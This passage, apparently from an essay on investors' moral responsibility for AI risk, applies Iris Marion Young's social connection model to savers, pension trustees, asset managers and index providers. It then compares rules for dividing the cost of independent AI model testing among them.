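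Index providers have the weakest claim that someone else made the choice, because they write the rules. They can reply that an index of the US market would misrepresent it if it left out Nvidia. That is a fair defence of the main index, but not of every rule. Nasdaq, for example, chose to admit the largest new companies after only 15 trading days. Providers could also publish a version without AI developers for investors who want one, much as S&P Dow Jones Indices already publishes capped and equal-weight versions of its indices. This would cost little, though perhaps few investors would use it.

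### Young's social connection model

Iris Marion Young developed a theory for situations in which almost everyone has a partial excuse. Her main example in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) is the clothing industry. Factory owners who pay very low wages can say that rivals would undercut them if they paid more. Exporters press the factories for low prices because large retailers press the exporters. The retailers rarely own the factories, and the American chain J.C. Penney bought from over 2,000 suppliers in more than 80 countries.

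Young calls the usual way of assigning responsibility the *liability model*. Under this model, people are responsible for a harm if they caused it, acted voluntarily and knew enough about what they were doing. Young would still use it for a manager who hires thugs to beat workers. But it doesn't work for an injustice that results from thousands of people following normal rules, because nobody can trace any one person's part in it.

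Under Young's *social connection model*, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it, even if none of them is to blame. Blaming one participant doesn't clear the others. This responsibility is mainly about the future. It involves questioning practices that people treat as normal and acting with other participants, because nobody can change the process alone. Young thinks people respond better to this approach than to blame, which makes them defensive and eager to accuse someone else.

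Participants don't all have the same responsibility. In a 2003 lecture, *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, Young suggested that people consider their connection to the injustice, their power, their privilege and their interest. Her book *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death, uses four tests:

- *Power:* how much someone can influence the process.
- *Privilege:* how much they benefit from it. People who benefit can often change their behaviour without serious hardship.
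- *Interest:* how much they would gain from change. Garment workers have the most to gain, so they share the responsibility even though they are the victims.
- *Collective ability:* whether they can act through a group that already exists, such as a union or a church.

An AI laboratory can say, like the factory owner in Young's example, that rivals would overtake it if it became more careful. But the AI industry has fewer decision-makers at the top than the clothing industry, and the liability model still applies to them. The existence of millions of shareholders would not excuse an executive who hid a failed safety test.

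Young's test of interest barely distinguishes between investors, because a catastrophe would threaten all of them. Her other tests distinguish between them more clearly. Pension funds rank especially high on collective ability, since they already pool their members' money and employ people to act for them. The table combines power and collective ability under "control" and calls privilege "benefit". It adds knowledge and the burden of acting, which affect how good an excuse someone has.

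| Who | Control | Knowledge | Benefit | Cost of acting | Resulting duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker in a default fund | Can switch funds but rarely votes | Usually little | Returns on her savings | High to give up shares, tiny to send a letter | Ask how the plan's manager votes and support joint requests |
| Private investor | Chooses the fund and sometimes a voting policy | Can look up the holdings | Returns on their savings | Some financial risk, little effort | Consider AI when choosing a fund or voting policy |
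| Pension trustee | Chooses the index, manager and mandate | Should know the fund's AI exposure | Little personally | Staff time, and possible losses for members or taxpayers | Measure the exposure and tell managers how to handle AI votes |
| Asset manager | Casts votes for millions of clients | Has specialist staff | Fees that rise with share prices | Low for voting, higher for campaigns | Publish a policy on AI risk and vote by it |
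| Index provider | Writes the entry rules | Knows the companies but may know little about AI safety | Licence fees | Low for a new version, high for changing the main index | Offer alternatives and consult users about rules for new listings |

The duties in the last column are judgments and don't follow automatically from Young's theory. She says people have some freedom in how they act on this kind of responsibility, much as parents decide when and how to teach a child to swim. She also accepts that nobody can work on every injustice they take part in. A saver who spends her free time campaigning against sweatshops may reasonably do nothing about AI beyond choosing a voting policy.

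A more serious objection is that responsibility may not depend on taking part. A saver who sells her fund no longer takes part as an investor, but she can write to a legislator as easily as before. Someone who has never owned shares may be able to help too. Young's model would explain why these people have a duty only if they took part in some other way, such as by paying for an AI product. It seems simpler to say that anyone who can easily reduce a great danger has some reason to do so, and that investors have extra reasons because they profit from the companies and have votes.

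The political scientist Mara Marin agrees that people in different positions have different responsibilities, but disputes Young's explanation, which relies on benefits and unequal power. She argues that unjust structures help make people the agents they are, and that this gives them the power to change those structures. For example, a trustee can rewrite a fund's mandate only because the pension system created the job of trustee. Her duty would then be tied to that role, whether or not she personally gains from AI.

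### Dividing the duty among investors

Suppose investors ought to pay $700 million a year for independent tests of AI models, and the stock market is worth $70 trillion. One saver has $100,000 in shares, and one index fund has $1 trillion. The table compares three ways to divide the cost and the work.

| Rule | What the saver owes | What the $1 trillion fund owes | If other investors refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
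| Size of stake | $1 | $10 million | Both still owe the same, and the rest goes unpaid |
| Power to act | Perhaps a letter to the manager | Votes and pressure wherever they could work | Those who can do more have to do more |
| Everyone answers for the whole | Up to $700 million | Up to $700 million | Either may have to cover the shortfall |

Dividing responsibility by stake is simple, and Kutz divides compensation among shareholders this way. But it can count the same money twice. If the trillion-dollar fund consists of ten million savers with $100,000 each, their $1 contributions already add up to the fund's $10 million, so either the savers or the fund should pay, not both. If the manager paid out of its own income instead, $10 million would be about 3% of what it earns in a year from a 0.03% fee.

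The size of a stake is also a poor measure of power. Suppose three shareholders own 49%, 48% and 3% of a company. Any two of them can win a vote together, so the smallest has as much voting power as the largest. A trillion-dollar fund can't outvote Alphabet's founders, however much of the company it owns. Under the power rule, the fund therefore has a heavier duty at Microsoft than at Alphabet, but under the stake rule it has the same duty for each dollar invested in either company.

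The power rule has a loophole, because a manager could reduce its duty by promising never to vote or by copying how other shareholders vote. To close it, the rule has to count power that a manager could easily have kept. A manager that passes its votes to clients has a better defence, as long as the clients get a real choice about AI.

Courts sometimes hold each wrongdoer liable for the whole harm. If two factories poison a river, the victims may be able to collect all their losses from one factory, which can then try to recover a share from the other. This rule protects victims when one wrongdoer has disappeared or gone bankrupt. But it makes no sense for the saver, who would owe 7,000 times what she has invested for something she barely influenced. The rule is appropriate for people who knowingly planned a wrong together, such as directors who agreed to hide a dangerous test result.

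A milder version would require each investor to keep helping until the job is done, as long as the cost is reasonable. The trillion-dollar fund could pay the entire $700 million with 0.07% of its assets, which would cost each of its savers $70 instead of $1. Those savers could fairly complain that investors in other funds were benefiting from the tests without paying for them. The stake rule would let the fund stop after paying $10 million, even if that meant no tests took place.

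Young rejects both extremes. Following the philosopher Larry May, she holds each participant partly responsible for the outcome but denies that anyone can isolate the size of each part. This describes the cause of a shared harm realistically, but a large fund could do very little and claim to have done its part. Investors can use different rules for different tasks. They can divide a bill in proportion to their stakes because money is easy to split, but they can't divide votes that way because only the person who controls a vote can cast it. The saver's $1 would not excuse her fund's manager from deciding how to vote at Microsoft.
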